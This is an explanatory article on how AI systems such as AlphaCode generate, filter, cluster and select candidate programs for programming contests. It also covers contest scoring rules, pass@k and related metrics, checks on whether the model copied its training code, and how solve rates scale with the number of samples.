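# Sampling, filtering and selecting candidate programs in competitive programming by AI systems

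## What does a programming contest demand, and how is success measured?

In competitive programming, people write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles in a limited time, and an automatic judge decides whether each program is correct. The best-known events are the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, and the regular online rounds on the website Codeforces. AI systems now attempt the same problems. Many of them write far more complete programs for each problem than a human could, called candidates or samples, and then pick a few to send to the judge. DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022, generated up to a million candidates per problem and submitted at most ten.

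A good result can therefore come from a model that writes good candidates, or from a procedure that finds the right ones among many bad ones. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI researchers called it an open question how hand-designed procedures compare with strategies a model learns on its own.

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. It writes a program by drawing one token after another at random according to those predictions, so two runs on the same problem usually give different programs. In reinforcement learning on test results, the model writes programs for practice problems, and a computer runs each one against tests with known answers. An update then makes whatever led to the passing programs more probable. In *Post-Training Language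 Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, for instance, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

### From statement to verdict

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses "Backspace", a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty, as its example. The input gives two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. A typist goes through s in order and, for each letter, either types it or presses Backspace instead, which deletes the last letter on the screen (or does nothing if the screen is empty). The program must print YES if the typist can end up with t, and NO otherwise. From "ababa", the typist can produce "ba" by pressing Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters, but cannot produce "bb".

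The statement also allows up to 100,000 such questions in one input. Each string may have up to 100,000 letters, and all the strings together may have at most 200,000. The program gets two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. These limits are a large part of the difficulty. A program could find the right answer by trying every combination of typing and Backspace, but the number of combinations grows from 64 for a string of six letters to a number with about 30,000 digits for 100,000 letters. AlphaCode found a fast solution that reads both strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves one letter back in both. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace there, so it skips that letter of s and the one before it.

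At the bottom of the statement stands a small example input with its correct output. Examples like this are the public tests, and contestants can run their programs on them as often as they like. Backspace has four example questions:

| s | t | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | YES |
| ababa | bb | NO |
| aaa | aaaa | NO |
| aababa | ababa | YES |

Passing the example tests is weak evidence that a program solves the problem. A program that tries every combination passes them, though it is far too slow. So does a program that prints YES if s ends in t and NO otherwise. That program is wrong because the typist can get "a" from "abc" by pressing Backspace instead of "c", even though "abc" does not end in "a".

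The hidden tests are meant to catch such programs. They are the judge's own inputs, including long strings and awkward cases, and contestants cannot see them during the contest. A submission is correct only if it prints the right output for every test within the time and memory limits. Otherwise the judge returns a verdict such as "wrong answer", "time limit exceeded" or "runtime error", usually with little further explanation. On Codeforces, the judge uses only a small set of "pretests" during the round, and the full set decides the result afterwards. The site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, set this out in its default rules more than a decade ago.

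A contestant or an AI system can also make up new inputs, here called generated tests. For Backspace, any two short strings will do. Nobody supplies the correct outputs for these tests, and a system that could compute them reliably would already have solved the problem. The tests are still useful because if two programs print different outputs for the same input, and the problem allows only one right answer, at least one of the programs is wrong.

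Researchers who build datasets are in a better position because they have correct human solutions to past problems, which help them make up for missing tests. Codeforces does not display in full any test longer than about 400 characters, so a dataset copied from the site lacks many of the large inputs that expose slow programs. Li and colleagues took 50 problems that one of their models had supposedly solved on such raw data, checked one program for each by hand, and found that 62% of the programs were wrong. They then altered existing inputs at random, kept the altered ones on which 30 correct human solutions agreed, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. The share of wrong programs fell to 4%, but 46% of the accepted programs should still have failed when programs that were right but too slow are included. Solve rates on a research dataset can therefore overstate how many problems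 a system would solve under a live judge.

### What a wrong submission costs

Contests penalize or limit wrong submissions, so an AI system cannot submit every program it writes. The rules vary between contests, and the differences affect which candidates are worth submitting.

Under the default Codeforces rules that MikeMirzayanov posted, a problem loses value with every minute of the round, and each earlier submission on that problem deducts another 50 points. A 500-point problem loses two points a minute, so one wrong attempt lowers the score as much as a 25-minute delay. There is no penalty for a submission that does not compile or fails the first pretest, and a solved problem is always worth at least 30% of its starting value. In a later user post, *Wrong submission penalty*, a contestant objected that the fixed 50 points are 20% of a 250-point problem but only 2% of a 2,500-point one.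 The rules do not limit the number of attempts. AlphaCode's researchers chose a limit of ten to imitate the penalty and to stop the system from using the hidden tests as a search tool.

The ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems they solve, counting all problems equally, and uses penalty time only to break ties. According to ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), a team's penalty time for each solved problem is the number of minutes from the start of the contest until the accepted submission, plus 20 for each earlier wrong attempt. A team that solves a problem after an hour, on its eleventh try, takes 260 penalty minutes instead of 60. Wrong attempts on a problem the team never solves add nothing. So a system with many plausible candidates should nearly always keep trying, because one more solved problem outweighs any number of penalty minutes.

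The IOI awards partial credit. Contestants face six problems over two days, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks, which are versions of the problem with their own constraints and points. Had Backspace been an IOI problem, one subtask might have limited the strings to 15 letters, and the program that tries every combination would have earned that subtask's points. Under the 2026 rules, a submission's score on a subtask is its worst result on any of that subtask's tests, and the contestant keeps the best score for each subtask across all their submissions. The rules list no deduction for a wrong submission, but they allow only 50 submissions per problem. The rules for the 2025 contest, which was used to evaluate several recent AI systems, are the same on all these points.

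In the IOI's example, a contestant submits two programs to a problem with two subtasks. The first program scores 30 and 10 points on them, and the second scores 0 and 40. The contestant receives 30 + 40 = 70, although neither program scored more than 40 in total. Submitting programs that are good at different things can therefore raise the contestant's score. The judge reports the score on each subtask after every submission, so a system can stop using attempts on a subtask once it has full marks there.

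### Measuring success

The simplest measure for a system that draws many candidates is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct when the system submits all k to the judge. If each candidate for a given problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

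In practice p is unknown. One could draw k candidates and see whether any of them passes, but a single yes or no per problem makes for a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, drew more candidates than they needed and used all of them. Their estimator, now the standard one, is the average over problems of

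1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here n is the number of candidates drawn for the problem (200 in the paper's experiments), c is the number of correct candidates, and k is the number of submissions being considered, which cannot exceed n. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator is the number of possible sets of k candidates, and the numerator is the number of those sets that contain only incorrect programs. For example, if n = 5, c = 1 and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs lack the correct program, so the estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

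This estimator is unbiased. Its average over many repetitions is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, because any k of the n candidates are statistically equivalent to k fresh ones. Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in this formula gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 in the small example, which is too low. The substitution amounts to drawing the k candidates with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues showed that it consistently underestimates, and that some of the error remains even when n is more than five times k.

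Pass@k does not account for the submission limit. Chen and colleagues described it as the result one would get if an oracle that already knew the tests picked the best of the k candidates. For contests, Li and colleagues therefore introduced n@k, the share of problems solved when a system draws k candidates and submits only n of them. (Here n is the number submitted, whereas in the pass@k estimator it was the number drawn.) The system may choose the n candidates by any method that uses only what a contestant could know, such as the public tests. When n equals k, the system submits every candidate, so n@k equals pass@k, which is also the highest score any selection method could achieve with those k candidates.

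The two measures can differ widely. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 short Python tasks with a single candidate each. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 candidates per task and kept the one whose tokens were, on average, most probable under the model, it solved 44.5% (1@100 in later notation). With an oracle choosing among the 100 candidates (pass@100), it solved 77.5%. For about a third of the tasks, then, the candidates included a correct program but the probability ranking did not select one.

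The IOI gives partial credit, so success there has to be measured in points. Score@k is the total a system earns if the best result among k candidates counts for each subtask, with no limit on submissions. Ficek and colleagues divide the candidates into separate runs of k, add up the highest scores on every subtask of every problem within each run, and average the totals over the runs. In the IOI's illustration above, Score@1 is 40 and Score@2 is 70. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a system built for the 2024 olympiad, scored 213 points out of 600 with 50 selected submissions per problem and 362.14 when it could submit 10,000.

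The same value of k can mean different amounts of work in different papers. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) drew k candidates for each subtask separately, so a Score@5,000 on a problem with 12 subtasks is based on 60,000 programs. Ficek and colleagues show the model the whole problem at once and need far fewer programs.

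### One chance in ten thousand

Suppose a model writes a correct program for some hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it draws ten candidates and submits them all, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9999^10, about 0.1%. If it draws 10,000, the chance that at least one of them is correct is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, about 63%. (The chance is not 100% because a batch of 10,000 holds one correct program only on average. Some batches hold two or three, and more than a third hold none.)

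But the system can submit only ten programs. If it can't tell good candidates from bad, it has to pick ten at random, and ten random picks from a pool of 10,000 are no more likely to include a correct program than the first ten it sampled. Its chance of success is therefore back at 0.1%.

A filter that keeps 1% of the candidates, including every correct one, leaves about 100 programs, each correct with probability 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Ten random picks then succeed with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The filter makes success about a hundred times more likely without changing the model or the candidates it generates.

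Public tests can filter about this strongly in practice. Li and colleagues found that they eliminated roughly 99% of AlphaCode's candidates, and a correct program always passes them, at least when each input has a single right output. But they cannot remove incorrect programs like the one that checks whether s ends in t, and in the example these programs hold the success rate at 10% when 63% was possible. Generating and selecting candidates are therefore separate problems. Better selection cannot raise the success rate above 63%, because in the remaining cases none of the candidates is correct. To exceed that limit, the model has to write more candidates or better ones.

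## How did AlphaCode get from a million programs to ten submissions?

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022, and *Science* published the paper that December. DeepMind's own account, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), put the system at about the level of the median competitor on Codeforces. Earlier language models had solved roughly 1% to 5% of the problems in comparable datasets. AlphaCode's model was still weak by later standards. It wrote each program without first working through the problem in text, and fewer than one program in a hundred passed even the public tests. Much of the design was therefore meant to generate programs efficiently and find the few good ones among them.

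### Training the model

Li and colleagues trained the model in five sizes, from about 300 million to 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In the first stage, pre-training, they used 715 gigabytes of public code in twelve programming languages, which they had copied from GitHub in July 2021. They cut each file at a random point and trained the model to write the second part from the first. A model with only this training writes fluent code but solves very few contest problems.

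In the second stage, fine-tuning, the same model trained on CodeContests, a dataset that the researchers built from past contests. Its training portion has 13,328 problems with an average of about 900 human submissions each, in C++, Python and Java. The model learned to produce a submission from the problem statement. The validation set has 117 problems that Codeforces published after the training data ended. The one-billion-parameter version solved 17.3% of them when it could submit ten of 10,000 samples per problem (10@10k), but only 7.0% without pre-training.

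Nearly two-thirds of the human submissions in the training data were wrong. Training on all of them alike would teach the model to imitate mistakes, and leaving out the wrong ones would discard most of the data. Li and colleagues instead added a line above each problem statement labeling the submission as correct or incorrect. When they sampled programs for new problems, they always set the label to correct.

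The AlphaCode researchers also tried asking the model for an incorrect solution. This lowered the solve rate with ten submissions but left pass@k about the same. The model apparently still wrote correct programs, but more of the wrong ones passed the public tests and could be chosen for the ten submissions instead.

Every contest problem has many correct solutions, which differ in algorithm and style. Ordinary training raises the probability of every program in the training data, so the model spreads its probability over hundreds of solutions per problem, including eccentric ones, even though a contestant needs only one. In an early training run, the model became worse at predicting human solutions to the validation problems after about 50,000 steps, yet the share of problems it solved kept rising. Li and colleagues suspected that it was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical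 ones.

GOLD, a method that Pang and He proposed in 2020, encourages this concentration. It is a form of offline reinforcement learning, which means that the model learns from a fixed collection of programs and not from its own attempts. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters along the gradient

−Σ ∇ log P(s),

where s runs over the tokens of a training program and P(s) is the probability that the model currently gives to the token s. AlphaCode's version of GOLD gives each token a weight:

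−Σ w(s) ∇ log P(s), with w(s) = max(√P(s), 0.05).

A token the model already considers likely, with P(s) = 0.81, has a weight of 0.9. A token with P(s) = 0.01 has a weight of only 0.1, so an unfamiliar way of writing the program has much less influence. Weights have a minimum of 0.05 to keep training stable. The model becomes more reliable at the kinds of solution it can already write, but covers fewer of the others.

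### Drawing a million different programs

Sampling speed depends heavily on how the network handles attention, the operation that uses earlier tokens to generate a new one. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For every earlier token, a standard head stores a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares a query from the new token with all the keys to determine how much of each value to use. Reading and updating these stored lists takes more time than anything else during sampling.

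AlphaCode used multi-query attention, in which heads have separate queries but share keys and values. The one-billion-parameter model has 11 query heads per layer and one shared set of keys and values, so it stores about one-eleventh as many keys and values per token as it would if each head had its own. The two largest models keep a few sets per layer. In a comparison at about one billion parameters, the AlphaCode design generated 4.74 samples a second on one of Google's TPU chips, compared with 0.37 for standard attention. When ten submissions were chosen from 10,000 samples per problem (10@10k), the solve rates were 17.3% and 17.0%, respectively.

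Splitting the network in two also saved computing time. A shallow encoder reads the problem statement, and a much deeper decoder writes the program. A single network that did both jobs solved slightly more problems (18.5%) with the same number of samples, but it drew only 1.23 samples a second. Li and colleagues preferred the split design, which drew samples almost four times as fast.

A million samples are of little use if most of them are the same program, so the researchers varied the prompts. They asked for Python in half of them and C++ in the other half. They also used two labels that Codeforces attaches to problems after a contest: a difficulty rating, from 800 to 3,500, and tags such as "greedy" or "number theory" that hint at the method. During training, the prompt contained a problem's real labels. Contestants cannot see these during a round, so for new problems AlphaCode drew labels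 at random for each sample.

The tags changed which algorithms the model wrote. The problem "Gregor and Cryptography" gives a prime number P, at least 5, and asks for two different numbers between 2 and P that leave the same remainder when they divide P. A program can search for such a pair, but 2 and P − 1 always work because both leave a remainder of 1. Of 2,048 samples with the tag "brute force", 9 were correct, and 3 of those printed the answer without searching. With the tag "number theory", 29 were correct, and 12 of those did not search.

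Random tags might help because some of them happen to be right, or because they make the samples more varied. To find out which, Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing tags for the one-billion-parameter model, with ten submissions from 1,024 samples. Using one random set of tags for all the samples on a problem gave a solve rate of 11.9%. New random tags for every sample gave 13.5% and the problem's true tags gave 13.3%, so varying the tags helped about as much as knowing the right ones.

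The last source of variety was the sampling temperature, a number by which the model's raw scores are divided before they become probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. AlphaCode used a temperature of 0.25, which would be very low for an ordinary model, but its training had divided the scores by 0.2 to reduce overfitting. Sampling at 0.25 therefore gave slightly more varied programs than sampling from the distribution the model had learned. The solve rate hardly changed over a wide range of temperatures.

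*A short comment on AlphaCode* questioned whether sampling on this scale could work for longer programs, because the number of samples needed might grow exponentially with a program's length. It suggested that if AlphaCode needed a million (10^6) samples for a 20-line program, it might need 10^60 for a 200-line one, but acknowledged that only an experiment could settle this. The estimate assumes that writing a 200-line program is like writing ten 20-line programs, each of which the model must get right independently. It also assumes that the model needs a million samples to get one short program right, but it needed far fewer on easy problems. On "Mocha and Math", for example, about 12% of the samples from the one-billion-parameter model were correct.

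### Filtering and clustering

AlphaCode next ran the samples on the problem's public tests and discarded those that failed. With the largest model, an average of 0.73% of the samples passed. Most of the discarded programs were valid code that did not solve even the problem's examples. For one of the larger models, about 90% of the Python samples and 62% of the C++ samples were syntactically valid.

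The share of programs that passed the public tests varied widely between problems. On about 10% of the validation problems, none of a million samples passed, so the system had nothing to submit. The share was close to zero on most problems, but on some, tens of thousands of programs passed.

*A short comment on AlphaCode* also objected that the method depended completely on having example inputs and outputs. That is correct, and it limits what we can conclude from AlphaCode's results about programming tasks without examples. The examples give AlphaCode no special advantage in a contest, because human contestants have them too and, as the comment noted, also benefit from them.

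When thousands of programs survive the filter, many differ only in variable names or layout and would receive the same verdict, so submitting several of them wastes attempts. AlphaCode therefore grouped the survivors by their behavior. A separate model generated new test inputs for the problem. It had the same architecture and pre-training as the main model but was fine-tuned to produce test inputs from problem statements. The system ran up to 8,192 surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and clustered those with identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each of the ten largest clusters, starting with the largest. If there were fewer than ten clusters, it went back to the largest and picked programs it had not yet submitted.

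Suppose 5,000 programs survive, of which 4,000 share the same mistake and only 100 are correct. Ten random picks include a correct program with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If the 100 correct programs all behave alike, they form one cluster, and the system is certain to submit one of them as long as no more than nine clusters are larger. Li and colleagues found that picking from the largest cluster to the smallest worked best, perhaps because correct programs tend to agree while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

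The test inputs do not have to be valid, because an invalid input can still produce different outputs from correct and faulty programs. "Backspace" allows only lowercase letters, but suppose the model generates "Abc" for s and "A" for t. A correct program will usually still print YES, because the typist can type "Ab" and then press Backspace instead of "c". The faulty program that checks whether s ends in t prints NO.

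Invalid inputs can also separate correct programs. A correct program that turns each letter into a number from 0 to 25 might crash on the capital letter and end up in a different cluster from other correct programs. If the inputs are too simple to expose a mistake, correct and incorrect programs share a cluster, and the system may submit an incorrect one. Using more inputs or more programs did not further improve results on the validation set.

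### How much training and selection contributed

Li and colleagues measured the effect of each technique by starting with a plain version of the one-billion-parameter model and adding the techniques one at a time. Every result in the table uses filtering on the public tests and allows ten submissions.

| Setting | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 6.7% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
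| + filling in hidden words of the statement | 6.6% | 12.5% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| + dividing scores by 0.2 in training | 7.7% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| + tags and ratings | 6.8% | 13.7% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| + correctness label and prediction | 10.6% | 16.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| + GOLD | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| + clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

(The second row adds an extra training exercise for the part of the network that reads the statement. The "prediction" in the fifth row is another exercise, in which the model guesses whether a human submission was correct. AlphaCode did not use these guesses to choose among its own programs.)

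With a million samples, clustering raised the solve rate by 4.2 percentage points, from 24.2% to 28.4%. The five other additions together had already raised it by 4.6 points. With 1,000 samples, those five added 5.7 points and clustering added nothing. One would expect this because, on average, only 0.59% of this model's samples passed the public tests. Filtering 1,000 samples leaves about six programs, and the system can submit them all. Filtering a million leaves about 5,900, so the choice of which ten to submit matters a great deal.

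The exact size of the gain is less certain. The validation set has 117 problems, so 4.2 points is about five problems. The paper's 95% confidence intervals, 23.1–24.4% without clustering and 27.5–29.3% with it, cover the variation between training runs and between samples, but not the choice of problems. The researchers also tuned the clustering settings on this validation set. With the 41-billion-parameter model and 100,000 samples, clustering added 3.6 points on the validation set (28.2% to 31.8%) but only 1.9 on a separate test set of 165 problems (27.7% to 29.6%). With a million samples and clustering, this model reached 34.2% on the validation set, the best result for any single model.

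Li and colleagues also plotted the solve rate against the number of samples for four ways of choosing what to submit. When the system picked ten samples at random without filtering, extra samples did not help. With filtering, the solve rate rose as samples were added, and clustering after filtering raised it further. The fourth curve, which showed perfect selection (pass@k), lay well above the other three, so for a considerable share of the problems the model had written a program that would have passed but the system did not submit it. The fourth curve is probably somewhat too high, because unlimited attempts give wrong or slow programs more chances to pass the dataset's incomplete tests. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor that still samples, filters and clusters programs, but adds a scoring model to pick the best candidate in each of the ten largest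 clusters.

### Ten contests on Codeforces

CodeContests gives credit to many slow programs, and AlphaCode would lose that credit in a real contest. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) ran 22 C++ programs by AlphaCode that they had collected from DeepMind's website as correct solutions. On the largest inputs the problem statements allow, more than a third did not finish within five seconds. The researchers had to make these inputs themselves, so the result does not prove that the official judge would have rejected the programs.

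Li and colleagues also submitted AlphaCode's programs to the official judge. They used all ten Codeforces contests from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. The system pooled samples from its two largest models. This combination had done best on the validation set (35.5%) but was no better than the largest model alone on the test set.

The researchers simulated a live entry with 7,500 TPU chips drawing samples throughout each contest. Clustering works best with many programs that have passed the public tests, so the system submitted in three batches rather than continuously. It sent one program after 12 minutes, five more after an hour, and the remaining four after 108 minutes, or earlier if enough programs had passed the tests. Clustering added two minutes each time. The researchers actually submitted the programs to Codeforces only after the contests had ended, then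 worked out where AlphaCode would have placed.

The researchers ran AlphaCode on the contests three times. To save computation, they reused the first run's samples in the second and third runs, but in a different order and with new test inputs for clustering. Averaged over all runs and contests, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%, meaning 54.3% of the participants did better. Its average rank in a single contest ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%.

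Codeforces penalizes later submissions, so AlphaCode's rank depends on when it would have submitted its programs. If AlphaCode had submitted everything immediately, its average rank would have been in the top 48.4%. With the largest possible time penalty, it would have been in the top 77.2%. More chips would have moved the rank towards the first figure, so the rank partly depends on how much hardware DeepMind assumed.

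Li and colleagues estimated AlphaCode's Codeforces rating at 1238, higher than that of 72% of the users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. They explained that this looks better than its contest ranking, in the top 54.3%, because stronger competitors enter more often, making the typical contest field stronger than the active users as a whole. On the day of the announcement, Una_Shem guessed a rating of about 1300 in a Codeforces post and named the three accounts that held AlphaCode's submissions, so that anyone could read the programs. DeepMind quoted the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, who had been sceptical, as saying that the system performed "at the level of a promising new competitor".

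In the first run, AlphaCode solved 15 problems across the ten contests. Most were among the easiest, and the hardest had a rating of 1700. It solved nine of the 15 with its first submission. In each of the three runs, it averaged 2.4 submissions per solved problem, not counting submissions for problems it never solved.

Selection could make a large difference even when the model's samples were the same. In one contest, AlphaCode solved only the easiest problem in all three runs. In the first run, it needed five submissions and ten minutes, and ranked in the top 91.2%. In the second, it succeeded on its first submission within two minutes, and ranked in the top 47.2%.

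In the second and third runs, the researchers also let the system continue beyond ten submissions. Its average rank improved to the top 48.8%, but it needed an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem. On one problem with the lowest possible difficulty rating, 800, the pool contained a correct program in both runs, but AlphaCode made 345 wrong submissions before a correct one in the second run and only seven in the third.

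The evaluation gave AlphaCode an advantage that contestants don't have. Some problems accept several right answers, and the example output in the statement may be one that most correct programs would not print. AlphaCode's filter compared outputs directly, so it would have rejected those programs. Li and colleagues therefore replaced such example outputs with the ones that most human solutions produced, which nobody could have known during the contest. They called the advantage slight, but it affected about five of the 23 problems AlphaCode solved in at least one run.

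### Did AlphaCode copy its solutions?

A model trained on hundreds of gigabytes of human code might solve problems by copying programs from that code. Open-source programmers also worried about the code's licences. DeepMind maintained that a model could not solve contest problems by copying earlier solutions, and Li and colleagues tested this claim in several ways.

The researchers took one human solution from each training problem and ran them all on the validation problems. None of these programs solved a validation problem. When the researchers divided old and new problems between the two sets at random, the same procedure solved 4.1% of the validation problems, because near-duplicates ended up in both sets. Training only on older material therefore ruled out success by copying entire programs.

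AlphaCode could still have copied the decisive part of a solution from its training data. Li and colleagues took 50 correct C++ programs and 50 correct Python programs that the model had written for 16 validation problems. For each program, they found the longest run of characters that also appeared anywhere in the training data, ignoring spaces and line breaks. They did the same for human solutions as a baseline.

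The passages that AlphaCode's programs shared with programs in CodeContests were slightly longer on average than those in human solutions. Very long ones were more common among humans, with about 3% of human solutions sharing more than 600 characters with a program in the dataset, compared with less than 1% of AlphaCode's. Most of the code AlphaCode shared was routine code for reading input, which programmers often paste from one solution to the next. One 805-character block of this kind appears in 1.66% of all human Python solutions in the dataset.

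This measure has a weakness, because renaming a single variable breaks a shared passage in two. The researchers also examined 50 of AlphaCode's programs by hand, splitting each into the longest pieces they could find in the fine-tuning data, and found no copied core logic.

Tests with altered problem statements also give evidence that the model was not simply matching problems to stored answers. One simplified problem asks for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list, and 17.1% of the samples from the one-billion-parameter model solved it. When the researchers changed one word in the statement, from "maximum" to "minimum", only 0.1% of the samples still solved the original problem.

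An independent study by Lertbanjongngam and colleagues was less flattering. They compared 44 AlphaCode programs, one in C++ and one in Python for each of 22 Codeforces problems, with 31,736 human solutions to the same problems. They split each program into overlapping groups of three tokens and measured the similarity of two programs as the number of groups they share divided by the number that occur in either. For example, the fragments "if (x != y); x++;" and "if (y == x); y++;" have a similarity of 0.24.

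Lertbanjongngam and colleagues compared each AlphaCode program with the most similar human solution and found an average similarity of 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Only 3.3% of the three-token groups in the C++ programs and 8.9% in the Python programs were absent from every human solution to the problem. Four programs, all for problems rated 800, were identical to a human solution. The researchers concluded that AlphaCode might not clone its training data directly but that its programs were a mixture of many people's code.

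These numbers are consistent with the findings of Li and colleagues, because the two studies compared AlphaCode's programs with different things. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues used human solutions to the same problems and did not search the training data. At least four of the 22 problems come from AlphaCode's validation set, so people wrote those solutions after the training data was collected, and AlphaCode cannot have copied them. Correct programs for the same easy problem are also likely to look alike whoever writes them, especially when the comparison uses the closest match among up to 1,000 human solutions. The study did not measure how similar a human's program is to its own closest match, so it cannot show whether 0.56 is unusually high.

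Neither study could have detected an algorithm that AlphaCode learned from an older problem and rewrote in new code. Human contestants often reuse algorithms this way, and the rules allow it.

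## Why do more samples solve more problems, and when does that stop?

AlphaCode solved more problems each time Li and colleagues drew ten times as many samples. The table shows the share of validation problems that its two largest models solved when the system could submit ten programs per problem (10@k).

| Model | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
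| 41 billion parameters | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41 billion, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Without clustering, the 41-billion-parameter model gained 7.0 percentage points from the first tenfold increase in samples, 4.3 from the second and 3.6 from the third. The third increase added 900,000 programs per problem, a hundred times as many as the first, but the model solved only about half as many additional problems.

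Li and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in samples raised pass@k, the solve rate without a submission limit, by roughly the same number of percentage points. 10@k followed a similar pattern, but its gains shrank slightly at large k.

Larger models' solve rates rose faster as samples were added. The two models in the table solve the same share of problems at 1,000 samples, but the larger one solves more at higher sample counts. Interpolating from the table, the larger model would need about 340,000 samples to reach 30.1%, which took the smaller one a million. Each sample from a larger model takes more computation, but when enough computation was available for sampling, larger models still solved more problems than smaller ones using the same amount.

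### Where the logarithm comes from

If each sample for a problem is correct with probability p = 1/1,000, the chance that at least one is correct is about 10% for 100 samples, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. The model goes from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding as the number of samples, k, passes 1/p, so the problem requires roughly 1/p samples.

A dataset contains problems with very different values of p. Suppose that log10 p is spread evenly over a range of width a, from −a to 0. With a = 10, a tenth of the problems have p between 1/10 and 1, another tenth have p between 1/100 and 1/10, and so on down to one in ten billion. With k samples, the model solves roughly the problems with p above 1/k, so the share it solves is

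log10(k) / a.

Each tenfold increase in k adds 1/a to this share. (The exact calculation allows for the gradual rise in each problem's chance of success. It adds about 0.25/a to the total but leaves the slope the same, except near the ends of the range.)

AlphaCode's three steps average 5.0 points, which corresponds to a = 20. With the small correction, the formula gives 16%, 21%, 26% and 31% for the four sample sizes, while Li and colleagues measured 16.9%, 23.9%, 28.2% and 31.8%. The fit is good for such a crude assumption. Taken literally, the assumption means that the hardest problems in the validation set would need about 10^20 samples each.

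The formula predicts equal steps, but the measured steps shrink. Chance may explain some of this, because 3.6 points is only about four of the 117 validation problems. But on the separate test set, the 41-billion-parameter model also gained less from the second step (4.5 points) than from the first (7.6 points). The values of log10 p need not be evenly spread, and there may be fewer problems with p near one in a million than near one in ten thousand.

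The submission limit also reduces the benefit of more samples. The formula describes pass@k, where one correct program anywhere in the pool is enough. In the earlier example, a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. If 1% of the candidates pass the public tests, a thousand samples leave about ten survivors, and submitting up to ten of them succeeds about 8% of the time. A million samples leave about 10,000 survivors, of which one in a hundred is correct, so ten random picks succeed about 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the chance that the pool contains a correct program rises from about 10% to near certainty.

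When submissions are picked at random from the programs that pass the public tests, extra samples help mainly on problems where very few programs pass. If one sample in 100,000 passes, a thousand samples usually include no program to submit, but a million include about ten. Clustering makes better use of a large pool, but even with it, the last tenfold increase in samples added only 2.4 points, or about three problems.

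### Repeated sampling with other models

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested in *Large Language Monkeys* whether other models improve with sampling in the same way. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from openly available models and measured coverage, another name for pass@k. On CodeContests, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. With enough samples, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more of the contest problems than OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o did with one attempt per problem.

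Coverage assumes that the system can try every sample on the hidden tests, so these figures are not contest results. Brown and colleagues measured the effect of selection on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the system had to pick one final answer without tests to check it. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage by Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Accuracy with the selection methods they tried, which used majority votes or a model that scores answers, rose by at most about one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting misses a correct answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 samples.

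For most models and tasks, a simple formula described how coverage c grew with the number of samples:

c ≈ exp(−A / k^b),

where A and b are positive numbers fitted to each model and task. Suppose b = 0.2 and the model solves 1% of the problems with one sample. The formula then gives 5% with 10 samples, 16% with 100, 31% with 1,000, 48% with 10,000 and 63% with 100,000. From 100 samples onwards, each tenfold increase adds 15 to 17 points, so on a logarithmic scale this part of the curve looks almost straight. Over a wider range it is S-shaped. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that their formula was less exact than the laws that relate a model's performance to its training, and some of their curves did not follow it closely.

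Models from the same family had S-curves of similar slope, shifted left or right along the logarithmic scale, so a better model needed fewer samples by a roughly constant factor to make the same gain in coverage. This seems to contradict the AlphaCode finding that larger models have steeper curves. The two findings may be partly compatible, because an S-curve is steeper in the middle than at the bottom, and over the same range of k a better model can be on a steeper part of the same curve.

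For any single problem, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Averaged over a whole dataset, however, the failure rate falls only as a power of k, which is much slower. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain this difference. It reports both patterns in Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia, a family of open research models, on 128 MATH problems.

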